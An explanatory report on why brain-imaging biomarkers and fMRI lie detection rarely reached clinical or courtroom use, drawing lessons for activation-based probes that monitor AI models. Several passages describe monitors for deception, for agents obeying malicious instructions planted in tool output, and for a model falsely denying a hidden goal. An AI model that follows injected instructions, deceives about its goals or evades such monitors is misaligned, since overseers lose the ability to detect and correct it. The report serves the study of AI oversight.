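# Why brain-imaging biomarkers rarely reached clinical use and what that implies for AI monitors

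## What are a biomarker and an activation-based monitor?

A biomarker is a measured biological characteristic, such as blood pressure, that indicates a disease, a state of the body or a response to treatment. For more than thirty years, researchers have also looked for biomarkers in brain activity, such as patterns that show whether a person has depression or is lying. They have published hundreds of candidates, but clinics and courts use very few of them.

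An activation-based monitor is a newer kind of test with a similar purpose, applied to an AI model. It uses the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A small classifier raises an alarm when these numbers resemble those from earlier examples of deception or of requests for help with a cyberattack. Google already runs such monitors on its public Gemini model, and researchers propose using them as evidence in safety audits. Much of the mathematics is the same as in the brain studies, so monitors may share the problems that kept most brain tests out of clinical use, if those problems came from this way of building a test rather than from brains themselves.

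### What the scanners measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use up oxygen, and nearby vessels usually respond by supplying more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons need. The scanner can detect this change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries. It measures the signal in voxels, small blocks of brain that are like pixels in three dimensions. Voxels in ordinary scanners are usually 3 to 4 millimetres wide (Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz, 2022, *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*), large enough to hold millions of neurons. The timing is also coarse, because the blood response peaks five or six seconds after the neural activity that causes it.

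The fMRI signal can mislead because it measures brain activity indirectly. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues estimated oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal while 40 people did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. The signal can fall in a patch of brain that is working harder if blood flow there doesn't rise enough to meet the extra demand for oxygen.

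Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp and follows events within milliseconds. But each electrode picks up the summed activity of millions of neurons near the brain's surface, and Meyer-Baese and colleagues put EEG's spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres.

### From scans to a verdict

Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012), in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, describe how researchers train a classifier on fMRI. Each scan becomes a list of numbers, x, with one number per voxel. Each scan also gets a label, such as "patient" or "healthy", "lie" or "truth". A learning algorithm works through some of the labelled scans, the training set, and gives every voxel a weight. The product is a formula:

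f(x) = w·x + b

Here w·x means "multiply each voxel's value by its weight and add up the results", and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The scan is put in one class if the total is positive and in the other if it is negative. The researchers then try the formula on a test set of scans that they did not use in training.

The kind of biomarker depends on what the labels record. If they record who has a disease now, the biomarker is diagnostic, meaning that it detects or confirms a condition or identifies a subtype of it. That definition comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group. One of its examples is sweat chloride, which doctors use to confirm cystic fibrosis. If the labels record what later happened to people who already had the condition, such as whether they relapsed, the biomarker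 is prognostic.

Two more kinds of biomarker relate to treatment. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than otherwise similar people to benefit from a treatment or be harmed by it. A response biomarker shows that the body has reacted to a treatment. Researchers can easily mistake a prognostic biomarker for a predictive one. A scan pattern that identifies the patients who recovered on a drug may simply identify patients who would have recovered anyway, and only a comparison group that didn't take the drug can show the difference.

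The same measurement can have more than one of these uses. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neurofilament light chain, a protein that signals nerve damage, in the motor neuron disease ALS. Its level helps forecast how the disease will progress, and a fall during treatment suggests that the drug is working. Each use needs its own evidence, so regulators want a stated context of use, which is the population, purpose and decision for which a test is validated.

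### A linear probe, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from those lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and, typically, one token.

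*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes while a model is answering, includes a case small enough to follow from start to finish. The researchers took 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings, and fed each one to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They recorded the activations at the last token, at five different layers. Call one such list h. For each layer they then fitted a set of weights w and a constant b on 70% of the comments, so that toxic comments would tend to get high scores and the rest low ones. The score of a new comment is

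s = w·h + b

and a standard function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The last ingredient is a threshold, the value above which the score counts as a positive. Here it was 0.5, which corresponds to s = 0. With the probe at layer 6, a friendly remark about a recipe came out at 0.025 (an s of about −3.7). An insult came out at 0.991 (about 4.7), and the software cut the model off after a single token.

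Those two comments make the probe look better than it is. On comments not used in training, it was good at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, but well short of perfect.

An activation-based monitor is a probe plus a rule and a threshold that turn its scores into an alarm. The rule matters because a real prompt may run to many thousands of tokens, each with its own score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several rules for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal when the harmful part is a few lines in a long document, so some of their designs take the highest score, or the highest average within a short sliding window. A monitor also needs a procedure for handling alarms. One arrangement they tested uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends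 the doubtful prompts to a second language model. That model had to read fewer than a tenth of the prompts, and the pair missed fewer attacks than the second model did alone. The probe is attractive because it adds only a little arithmetic to the activations Gemini already computes.

The probe's formula is the scan classifier's formula with h in place of x. Both methods usually have far more measurements than examples, so they can fit their training data perfectly even when the measurements contain no information about the property. A brain scan has tens of thousands of voxels, and many studies have scanned only a few dozen people. In an experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the probe had 8,192 activations and only 100 labelled examples. The researchers therefore scored it only on examples it had not trained on. They also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with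 randomly shuffled labels, to measure how well the probe would score by chance.

One difference from brain imaging is that a computer can store a model's activations exactly as the model computed them, whereas functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, through blood flow.

Toxicity is easy to label because people can read a comment and vote. Auditors are more concerned with strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another to bring about some outcome. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower property, the knowing falsehood, in which a model states something it believes to be false. A misleading truth can be strategic deception without being a knowing falsehood, and a character's lie in a story the user asked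 for might be a knowing falsehood without being strategic deception. To label training examples for either property, someone must first establish what the model believed.

### Scoring a test

Suppose a test faces 100 true cases and 100 non-cases, and at its chosen threshold the results are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 80 | 20 |
| 100 non-cases | 10 | 90 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 80%. Papers on AI often call it recall or the detection rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test leaves alone, here 90%, and the remaining 10% is the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms; raising it does the opposite. (Neither number gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true, which also depends on how common true cases are.)

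Because sensitivity and specificity shift with the threshold, researchers like to report a figure that does without one. The AUROC is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of the case and S⁻ that of the non-case. With 100 of each there are 10,000 pairs to compare. A test that guesses gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every case above every non-case gets 1. The toxicity probes in *Undercurrent* scored between 0.82 and 0.85.

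A test with a high AUROC can still be useless at the false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate. Suppose a test scores 100 true cases and 100 non-cases. Eight of the non-cases score higher than every true case, and the other 92 score lower than every true case. The true case scores higher in 9,200 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of non-cases, the threshold must be high enough to exclude at least three of the eight high-scoring non-cases. That puts it above every true case, so the test detects none of them.

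Something close to this happened in Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which built a monitor to predict when an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in the output of one of its tools. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The sample is small (Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases), and the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the alarm budget applies to cases of ten attempts each. But an operator has to budget for alarms in some such unit, and the result could not be predicted from the AUROC. Other monitors do well on both measures. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a more elaborate probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The probe had an AUROC of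 0.995 and a sensitivity of 94% at a false-positive rate of 3%.

### From a finding to a usable test

Most biomarkers begin as an average difference between patients and healthy people. Such a difference can be real but too small to show which group a given person belongs to. Suppose patients score 0.3 standard deviations higher than healthy people on some brain measure, with a bell-shaped spread in both groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference is nearly seven standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Yet the best possible cut-off classifies only 56% of people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing, and the AUROC is 0.58. Real brain data show a broadly similar pattern. *Large Individual Differences in Functional Connectivity in the Context of Major Depression* breaks down the variation in how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.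 Of the variation the analysis could explain, about half was common to everyone, another 45% was specific to the individual, and about 5% came from differences between groups, including those by diagnosis.

Individual classification is thus a separate stage, and a classifier that passes it has usually done so on data from the same source as its training set. External validation means testing the finished classifier, unchanged, on data from a different source. Many classifiers are never tested this way. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, a 2024 review, cites two earlier surveys of prediction models in psychiatry (not only those based on scans), in which 20.0% and 29.9% of the studies had validated their models externally. Probes can also perform poorly on data unlike their training set. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short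 prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe to handle long prompts.

Even a test that is accurate everywhere may do no good. If every patient gets the same treatment whatever the scan shows, the scan has changed nothing. In medicine, a test that improves decisions is said to have clinical utility. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1991 scheme by Fryback and Thornbury with six levels: a reliable image, an accurate diagnosis, a change in the doctor's opinion, a change in treatment, a benefit to the patient and a benefit to society. Success at each level is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it, and imaging research rarely gets beyond the first two. The best evidence of clinical utility would come from a randomised trial in which doctors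 treat some patients with the help of the test and others without it, as *An overview of statistical methods for biomarkers relevant to early clinical development* recommends.

Gao proposes comparable levels of evidence for monitors. At the lowest level, the probe ranks new examples well. At the next, it improves on a competitor that, like a text-based monitor, sees only what the model receives and writes. At the highest, the probe uses a threshold fixed in advance, keeps false alarms on new data within a set limit, and still catches enough of the cases it is meant to detect. Gao tested monitors in four settings, and none reached the highest level. Gao treats whether the alarm makes anyone safer as a separate question.

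The last stage is adoption, for which a medical test must satisfy regulators and then whoever pays for it. Medicare, the US public insurer, uses Fryback and Thornbury's levels among other criteria when it decides what to cover, and *Beyond Accuracy* notes that data good enough for the regulator may not be good enough for the insurer. Khalsa and colleagues judge that few biomarkers in psychiatry have progressed beyond exploratory use. AI companies face no equivalent sequence of requirements, so a monitor can be adopted before some of the middle stages are finished. Google, for example, deployed its cyberattack probes in Gemini after its own tests.

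A brain test could therefore have stopped at any of five stages: the group difference, individual classification, external validation, proof that decisions improve, or adoption. The rest of this report is about where the brain tests did stop and whether AI monitors face the same obstacle.

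## Why can no brain scan diagnose depression or schizophrenia?

Psychiatrists diagnose depression and schizophrenia by talking to patients and comparing their symptoms with a published list. They order brain scans mostly to look for a tumour, brain shrinkage or some other visible cause, but no scan can confirm either diagnosis. Two other tests, one of a hormone and one of brain waves, came closer to routine use than any scan, and both had problems that later appeared in imaging.

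### A hormone test for depression

Cortisol is a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress. A high level normally causes the body to make less of it. Dexamethasone is a drug that acts like cortisol, so a dose at bedtime keeps most people's cortisol low through the next day. In some people with severe depression, cortisol rises again within hours. Doctors already used this dexamethasone suppression test to detect Cushing's syndrome, a disease of excess cortisol, and they still do.

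*A Specific Laboratory Test for the Diagnosis of Melancholia* (Carroll et al., 1981) adapted the dexamethasone suppression test for psychiatry, using results from 438 people. In the final version, the patient took one milligram of dexamethasone late in the evening and gave blood at 4 p.m. and 11 p.m. the next day. A cortisol level above 5 micrograms per decilitre in either sample counted as positive. The paper reported a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 96% for melancholia, a severe form of depression. The test would miss a third of cases, but a positive result seemed to nearly confirm the diagnosis.

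Many hospitals adopted the test, but later figures for its accuracy were worse. A task force of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) reviewed the evidence in 1987 and put the sensitivity for major depression at only 40% to 50%, so a normal result did little to rule out depression. Healthy volunteers still rarely tested positive, but positive results were much more common in patients with dementia and other psychiatric disorders, and in people who had lost weight, were withdrawing from alcohol or were taking certain common drugs. The task force judged the test of limited use in ordinary practice.

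Part of the drop came from a change in who took the test. Carroll and colleagues had validated it for melancholia, but clinics used it for major depression, a much broader diagnosis, without new evidence to support that use. The test also produced false positives because cortisol regulation, though abnormal in many depressed patients, is abnormal in many other people too.

### A brain-wave test for ADHD

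In July 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised NEBA, an EEG device to help assess patients aged 6 to 17 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The device computes the ratio of slow "theta" waves to fast "beta" waves from a recording of 15 to 20 minutes. Children with ADHD have, on average, more theta waves and fewer beta waves than other children, and some early studies reported that the ratio identified ADHD with a sensitivity and specificity well above 80%. Doctors were to use the device alongside a full clinical evaluation, either to support a diagnosis they had already reached or to help decide on further testing.

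In *A Decade of EEG Theta/Beta Ratio Research in ADHD*, Arns, Conners and Kraemer (2013) pooled the published studies and found that the gap in theta/beta ratio between children with and without ADHD had shrunk over the years, partly because the ratio had risen among children without ADHD. They concluded that the ratio was not a reliable diagnostic measure.

In 2016 the American Academy of Neurology advised against using the theta/beta ratio outside research, either to confirm a diagnosis or to support further testing, the two uses that the FDA had authorised. The academy relied on two well-designed studies in which the ratio, combined with the strength of beta waves at the front of the head, had classified about nine in ten participants correctly. It found this too inaccurate because a false positive could lead to a wrong diagnosis and unnecessary treatment for a child. Nobody knew whether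 doctors would diagnose better with the EEG result than without it.

The regulator and the neurologists were answering different questions. NEBA had been shown to classify individuals, but it reached the market without proof that it improved decisions. Some tests reach the market with even less evidence. *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (Abi‐Dargham, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood test for autism that a company sold to consumers without FDA approval. The test was based on a study of 708 preschool children in which its sensitivity was 53% and its specificity 91%, and nobody had shown that it improved screening or diagnosis.

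### Fifty years of scans

In 1976, Eve Johnstone and colleagues used computed tomography, a form of X-ray scanning, to compare 18 people with schizophrenia and eight healthy people. The patients had larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. *Why doesn't neuroimaging work in psychiatry?* (McCutcheon, Jauhar and Pillinger, 2025) credits this finding with placing schizophrenia "firmly within the skull". Thousands of studies followed, using ever better scanners. They taught researchers a good deal about how antipsychotic drugs work but did not produce a diagnostic test. A 2012 review, *The challenges and promise of neuroimaging in psychiatry*, found no clinically relevant biomarkers for mental disorders. Ten years later, *Functional neuroimaging in psychiatry and the case for failing better* found that functional imaging still played no part in clinical decisions.

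Some people claimed that scans could already diagnose individual patients and guide their treatment, which led the APA's assembly to ask for a formal position. Michael First and seven colleagues reviewed the evidence for the APA and published a summary in 2018. They took their standard from a 1998 consensus on tests for Alzheimer's disease. A diagnostic biomarker should have a sensitivity of at least 80%, and a specificity of at least 80% against other psychiatric and medical disorders. Two independent research groups should confirm the result in separate samples. The test should also be reliable, and ideally cheap, simple and non-invasive.

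No imaging test for a primary psychiatric disorder met the standard. The work group made an exception for dementia and related conditions, where scans had done better. It found no brain region for which two independent studies had both exceeded 80% on sensitivity and specificity, even when the studies compared patients with healthy people, which is the easier task. The main reason it gave was that the differences between patients and others were too small.

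### How much the groups overlap

*Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Leenings and colleagues, 2022) showed how small these differences are. It compared 861 people who had or had once had major depression with 948 healthy people. Two German centres followed one protocol, and trained staff interviewed every participant. This addressed a common criticism, that weak results came from studies that mixed different scanners, procedures and ways of diagnosing. The researchers measured brain structure, the wiring between regions, activity at rest and activity during a task. From each type of scan they then picked the single measure on which the two groups differed most, which makes the scans look better at telling the groups apart.

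Even so, the distributions of patients and healthy people overlapped by 87% to 95%. Classification accuracy, measured as the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 54% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Limiting the patient group to people who were currently or chronically depressed barely changed these results.

The arithmetic behind these figures is simple enough to follow for the largest difference they found. Diagnosis accounted for 1.7% of the variation in that measure, after allowing for age, sex and scanner. For two groups of about equal size, this share (call it η²) converts into a distance d between the group averages, in standard deviations:

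d = 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²)) = 2 × √(0.017 / 0.983) ≈ 0.26

Suppose patients' scores and healthy people's scores form bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages and puts a share Φ(d/2) of each group on the correct side, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The area where the curves overlap is 2 × (1 − Φ(d/2)). If d is 0.26, Φ(d/2) is about 0.55, so the test would flag about 55 of every 100 patients and 45 of every 100 healthy people.

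This simple model matches the real data closely. *More Alike Than Different* (2021), the preprint of the same study, gives an accuracy of 55.4% for the measure in question, the strength of a connection between a visual region and a region involved in touch and movement. Larger differences would have these effects:

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Classified correctly | Overlap |
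|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 65% |
| 1.68 | 80% | 40% |

The last row shows what the APA's work group required. To meet that requirement, the best measure in the study would have had to separate the groups more than six times as widely as it did.

This was hard to see from the usual statistics. In that analysis of 1,345 people, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about twice in a million tries, before correcting for the thousands of connections tested.

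Some studies find larger differences. Kochunov (2025) scored people on how closely their brains resembled the typical pattern of depression. The scores of patients and healthy people differed by 0.33 to 0.90 standard deviations when based on brain function, compared with 0.09 to 0.20 when based on brain structure. People with higher scores on one of the functional measures also had more severe symptoms. But if the bell-curve model holds, even a difference of 0.90 standard deviations gives an accuracy of only 67%.

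### Combining thousands of weak measures

A single measure was perhaps never likely to be enough, but a classifier can combine thousands. If k measures are independent and each separates the groups by d, together they separate the groups by d × √k. About 40 independent measures as good as the best one in the 2022 study would reach a separation of 1.68 and so meet the APA's standard. A scan provides far more than 40 measures, so it was reasonable to hope that combining them would work.

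In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), Winter, Blanke and colleagues tested whether models could identify depression from brain scans of nearly the same people, 856 patients and 945 healthy participants. They trained 4 million models, using several kinds of learning algorithm and every type of scan, and tested each model on people whose data had not been used to train it. Average accuracy ranged from 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing, to 62.0%. In a partly separate check on 1,198 people from another study, models that used brain structure did no better.

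In the bell-curve model, 62% corresponds to a distance of about 0.6. Five or six independent measures of the 2022 kind would be enough to produce that distance, so the rest of the measures that went in must have been uninformative or repeated the same information. Combining different types of scan didn't help either. Winter, Blanke and colleagues suggest in their preprint that redundancy is a plausible reason, since the predictions from the better types of scan tended to agree with each other.

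Two short questionnaires distinguished patients from healthy participants more accurately than any scan did. The one on childhood maltreatment was 70.5% accurate, and the one on social support was 70.6% accurate. The comparison is a little unfair, because depression can make people's memories more negative and their friends seem more distant. The questionnaires may therefore have partly measured the illness itself, but a doctor choosing between them and a scan would still have little reason to order the scan.

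Earlier studies had often reported much higher accuracies, above 80%. Most were small, and *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes an odd consequence, that larger studies of depression reported lower accuracy than small ones. The diagnoses might also be partly to blame, since psychiatrists often disagree about who has depression. When Winter, Blanke and colleagues corrected for that with a very pessimistic estimate of how often doctors agree, their best result rose to about 73%, still short of the standard.

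Many AI probes don't have the problem of small differences. The toxicity probes in *Undercurrent* separated toxic from harmless comments by the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations, about five times the separation achieved by the best single measure of depression. However, toxicity is easy to detect because it is visible in the text.

### The same findings in different disorders

A scan that separated depressed people from healthy people would not solve a clinic's problem, because healthy people rarely come in to ask whether they have depression. A psychiatrist has to tell depression from anxiety, bipolar disorder, early dementia or the effects of a drug. Suppose a scan flags 80% of people with depression and 20% of healthy people, which just meets the APA work group's targets. If it also flags 70% of people with anxiety disorders, its specificity against them is only 30%. A clinic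 that scans 100 patients with depression and 100 with anxiety would then get 150 positive results, almost half of them wrong.

*Identification of a Common Neurobiological Substrate for Mental Illness* (Goodkind et al., 2015) pooled 193 studies of brain structure covering six diagnoses, including schizophrenia, depression and addiction. Grey matter loss appeared across the diagnoses in the same three places, one in the middle of the frontal lobe and one deep in each side of the brain. Studies of brain activity during mental tasks have also found shared disturbances across diagnoses. Yet no single symptom appears in the criteria for all of these disorders.

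Depression and anxiety are especially hard to tell apart. *Breaking the norm*, a 2026 study of brain structure in the two disorders, reports that they share many genetic risks and that up to 26% of patients have both. In Winter, Blanke and colleagues' sample, 31% of the people with depression had also had an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. A classifier trained to distinguish such patients from healthy people could easily learn a pattern of anxiety, or of feeling ill in general, and its accuracy would look the same as if it had learned a pattern specific to depression.

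Researchers disagree about why the findings are so similar. One view is that the diagnoses are at fault. Committees defined them by symptoms, long before anyone could look at a living brain, so each diagnosis may not match a single biological cause. *More Alike Than Different* cites an analysis of about 3,700 patients with depression who had more than 1,000 different combinations of symptoms. The most common combination accounted for only about 2% of the patients. A scan may find very little that all these people have in common. McCutcheon and colleagues suspect that most patients have nothing comparable to the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease, and that the trouble often lies in how healthy tissue learns and controls behaviour, which they compare to a software problem.

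The other view is that the scans are too crude. Disorders might differ in particular cells or chemical signals that nobody can measure safely in a living person, while scanners pick up only broad effects such as stress, poor sleep or medication. Both views could be partly right, but they imply different next steps, since better scanners would help if the scans are too crude and would do little if the first view is correct.

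### Choosing a treatment instead

Many researchers have stopped looking for a diagnostic scan. McCutcheon and colleagues think imaging would help psychiatrists most in choosing a treatment. A doctor can usually recognise depression in conversation but has no good way to tell which drug will work. Abi‐Dargham and colleagues likewise doubt that a test would often override what a patient reports. They would give priority to tests that guide risky decisions, such as whether to prescribe clozapine, an antipsychotic that can transform a patient's life but has serious side effects. One of their most promising candidates is an fMRI measure of how the striatum, a region deep in the brain, connects with other regions. It might predict which people with schizophrenia will respond to treatment.

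The usual study gives every scanned patient the same drug, so researchers can't tell whether a biomarker is predictive or only prognostic. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain scan pattern recover on drug A, compared with 40% of the others. If the same percentages recover on drug B, the pattern is only prognostic and gives a doctor no reason to prefer either drug. If instead 55% of both groups recover on drug B, the pattern is predictive, and patients with it should take A while the others take B. Telling these cases apart requires a trial in which everyone is scanned first and then assigned a drug at random, and McCutcheon and colleagues want imaging built into such trials.

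According to *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry*, a 2026 review, the most reasonable use of psychiatric biomarkers is to identify patients who are likely to relapse or become chronically ill, so that doctors can follow them more closely. This use is more modest and might be easier to achieve, but it helps only if closer follow-up prevents relapses.

*Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases* (Helson and Kumar, 2025) objects to the more basic practice of comparing a group of patients with a group of healthy people. The argument starts from a small computer experiment. Helson and Kumar trained two initially identical neural networks to add up the last few entries in a series of numbers. Each network had its own output layer, which turned its internal activity into an answer. Both learned the task about equally well, with errors of 4.3 and 5.1 on the measure used in training, but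 randomness in the training left them with different internal connections. When Helson and Kumar attached the first network to the second one's output layer, the error jumped to 61.3, even though the first network's activity was as "healthy" as before.

Some researchers argue that two healthy brains can do the same thing with different patterns of activity, and that two patients can have the same symptom for different reasons. Hallucinations in schizophrenia, for example, seem to arise through different pathways in different people. If patients share no common pattern, more data and better algorithms will not help. These researchers propose instead measuring the same people repeatedly with several methods at once, sorting them into biologically similar subgroups, and looking for changes from each person's own earlier state.

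The argument explains why a shared pattern may be missing but doesn't prove that it is. A network with a single task can solve it in countless ways, but Helson and Kumar point out that brains must handle many of the same tasks, which limits how much they can differ. They also accept that group comparisons have worked where the abnormality is large, as with the electrical discharges of epilepsy. Their proposal would be expensive because it depends on scanning people before they fall ill.

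Their experiment bears directly on AI monitors because it was about artificial networks. A probe fitted to one model may be useless on another that behaves the same way. But a developer who trains a probe on a model and runs it on the same model avoids this problem. The developer also has thousands of measurements from one individual in known conditions, which is what Helson and Kumar want for patients.

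Etkin and Mathalon (2024), in *Bringing Imaging Biomarkers Into Clinical Reality in Psychiatry*, focus more on which instrument could work in practice. They favour EEG, which is cheap, widely available and fairly reliable, meaning that it gives similar readings when the same person is tested again. Structural MRI is very reliable but has yet to show a clear clinical use. Functional MRI (fMRI) may capture more of what matters, but its readings vary too much between sessions and are hard to standardise between hospitals. *Opportunities for use of neuroimaging in de-risking drug development*, written from the drug industry's perspective, similarly concludes that fMRI in its present form is unlikely to work as a clinical biomarker. Etkin has a stake in the answer because he founded Alto Neuroscience, which develops psychiatric drugs for patients it selects with EEG and other tests.

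Drug trials have begun to select patients by biomarker, with mixed results. In 2024 Alto reported that its drug ALTO-100 had done no better than a placebo in people with depression and poor memory, the group the company had expected to benefit. A year later, the drug liafensine did better in ENLIGHTEN, a trial in people with treatment-resistant depression who carried a particular genetic variant. Patients on the drug improved by about four points more than those on a placebo, on a 60-point scale. This shows that liafensine helped carriers, but not that it helps them more than other patients, which would have to be true for the variant to guide treatment. Neither trial used a brain scan to choose its patients. Alto used memory tests, and ENLIGHTEN used a genetic test.

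## How did courts treat brain-based lie detection?

A judge has to decide whether a jury may hear a new kind of scientific evidence, and has to give reasons. The rulings on brain-based lie detection therefore describe in some detail what a promising test still lacked. The most thorough ruling came in *United States v. Semrau*, a Tennessee fraud case in which the defendant offered fMRI scans as evidence that he was telling the truth.

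### What the laboratory had shown

Two American start-ups, No Lie MRI and Cephos, which was founded by Steven Laken, sold lie detection by fMRI in the late 2000s. They licensed the technique from the universities of Pennsylvania and South Carolina, which had applied for patents on it, according to *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012). No Lie MRI claimed on its website that its accuracy was over 90% and predicted 99% after further development (quoted in Nancy Kanwisher's chapter of *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit*, Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009).

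In the group's basic experiment, each participant "stole" a ring or a watch, hid it in a locker and then, inside the scanner, denied having taken either, so one denial was false and the other true. The researchers used some of the participants to find brain areas that were more active during the lies. For each of the others, they counted the voxels in those areas that responded more strongly to questions about the ring than to neutral questions, and did the same for the watch. They judged the item with the higher count to be the stolen one, and were right for 90% of these participants. In a repetition at a second site, the method was right for 25 of 29 participants (86%). Across its studies, the group reported accuracies of 86% to 93%.

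Kanwisher objected that this was not really lie detection. The researchers had told everyone to lie about one of the two objects and only had to work out which one, whereas a court needs to know whether a person is lying at all.

The evidence was also thin. In the *Amended Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, 2010), Tu Pham, the magistrate judge in *Semrau*, counted thirteen studies of fMRI lie detection from 2001 to 2008, with between 5 and 31 participants each. Ten reported only group averages, and the other three tried to tell lies from truths within individuals. Kanwisher had also found three such studies, two of which analysed the same scans of 26 people.

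### Guilty and innocent volunteers

*Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, including Laken, 2009) describes an experiment that came closer to a real accusation. The researchers randomly assigned healthy adults to two groups. One group committed a mock crime, damaging and stealing compact discs that held incriminating video footage, and also picked up an envelope from a researcher. The other group did neither task. In the scanner, everyone had to say that they had picked up the envelope and had not sabotaged anything, so the mock criminals were lying about the discs and the others were lying about the envelope.

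Everyone also took the ring-and-watch test, which this time gave the right answer for only 25 of 36 people. The researchers judged the mock crime only in those 25, for whom the method was already known to work, and reached a verdict on 24:

| | Judged deceptive about the crime | Judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 9 guilty participants | 9 | 0 |
| 15 innocent participants | 10 | 5 |

The test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 33%. More than half of the people it flagged as liars were innocent. It classified 14 of the 24 people correctly, while classifying everyone as innocent would have been correct for 15.

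Kozel and colleagues concluded that the test might help clear a suspect, since no guilty participant had passed, but could not show that a suspect was guilty. This was the state of the science when Laken agreed to scan a defendant in a criminal trial.

### Pass, fail, pass

Lorne Semrau was a psychologist whose two companies arranged psychiatric care for nursing-home patients in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing public insurers for more expensive services than the psychiatrists had recorded, and of charging separately for a test for involuntary movements that should have been billed as part of an ordinary visit. They estimated the overpayment at about $3 million. Semrau said the billing codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from the insurers' contractors. The case depended largely on whether he had meant to cheat.

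Semrau's lawyer approached Laken in late 2009. Cephos covered the costs, and Laken acknowledged that the company could profit if courts began to accept such tests. Laken and the lawyer wrote the questions together, one set for each accusation. One asked, "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" Before each answer, Semrau saw an instruction on the screen to lie or to tell the truth.

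Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* explains how Cephos scored Semrau's scans. Semrau claimed to be lying in half of his answers and telling the truth in the rest. Cephos compared the activity of three brain regions in the two halves, on the theory that lying makes these regions more active. If they were less active while he denied fraud, Cephos took the denials to be true.

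On 30 December 2009, Semrau passed the scan about billing codes and failed the one about the movement tests. He complained that he was tired and that the long questions were hard to read in time. Laken wrote shorter questions and scanned him again about the movement tests two weeks later, in the evening. Semrau passed, and Laken reported that Semrau's brain showed he was truthful on both subjects.

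Tiredness may have spoiled the second scan. Laken testified that it could lower accuracy by almost 25 percentage points. But none of the studies Laken cited had retested somebody who failed, and Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown Semrau to be deceptive again. Retesting until a person passes also makes the test easier for liars to pass. If a liar has a 20% chance of passing any one scan and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 36% in two scans and 49% in three.

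The prosecutors didn't know about the scans until afterwards, so they couldn't suggest questions or watch. Laken testified that nobody would have released the results if they had been unfavourable. An auditor would face the same difficulty if an AI company ran a monitor on its own model and published the result only if it was favourable.

### An overall impression of truthfulness

At the hearing, the prosecutor read questions from the first scan and asked whether Semrau had answered each one truthfully. Laken replied that he didn't know and could say only that the answers were truthful "overall". He agreed that some might have been lies. The test compared brain activity across a whole set of answers, so it produced one result for the set.

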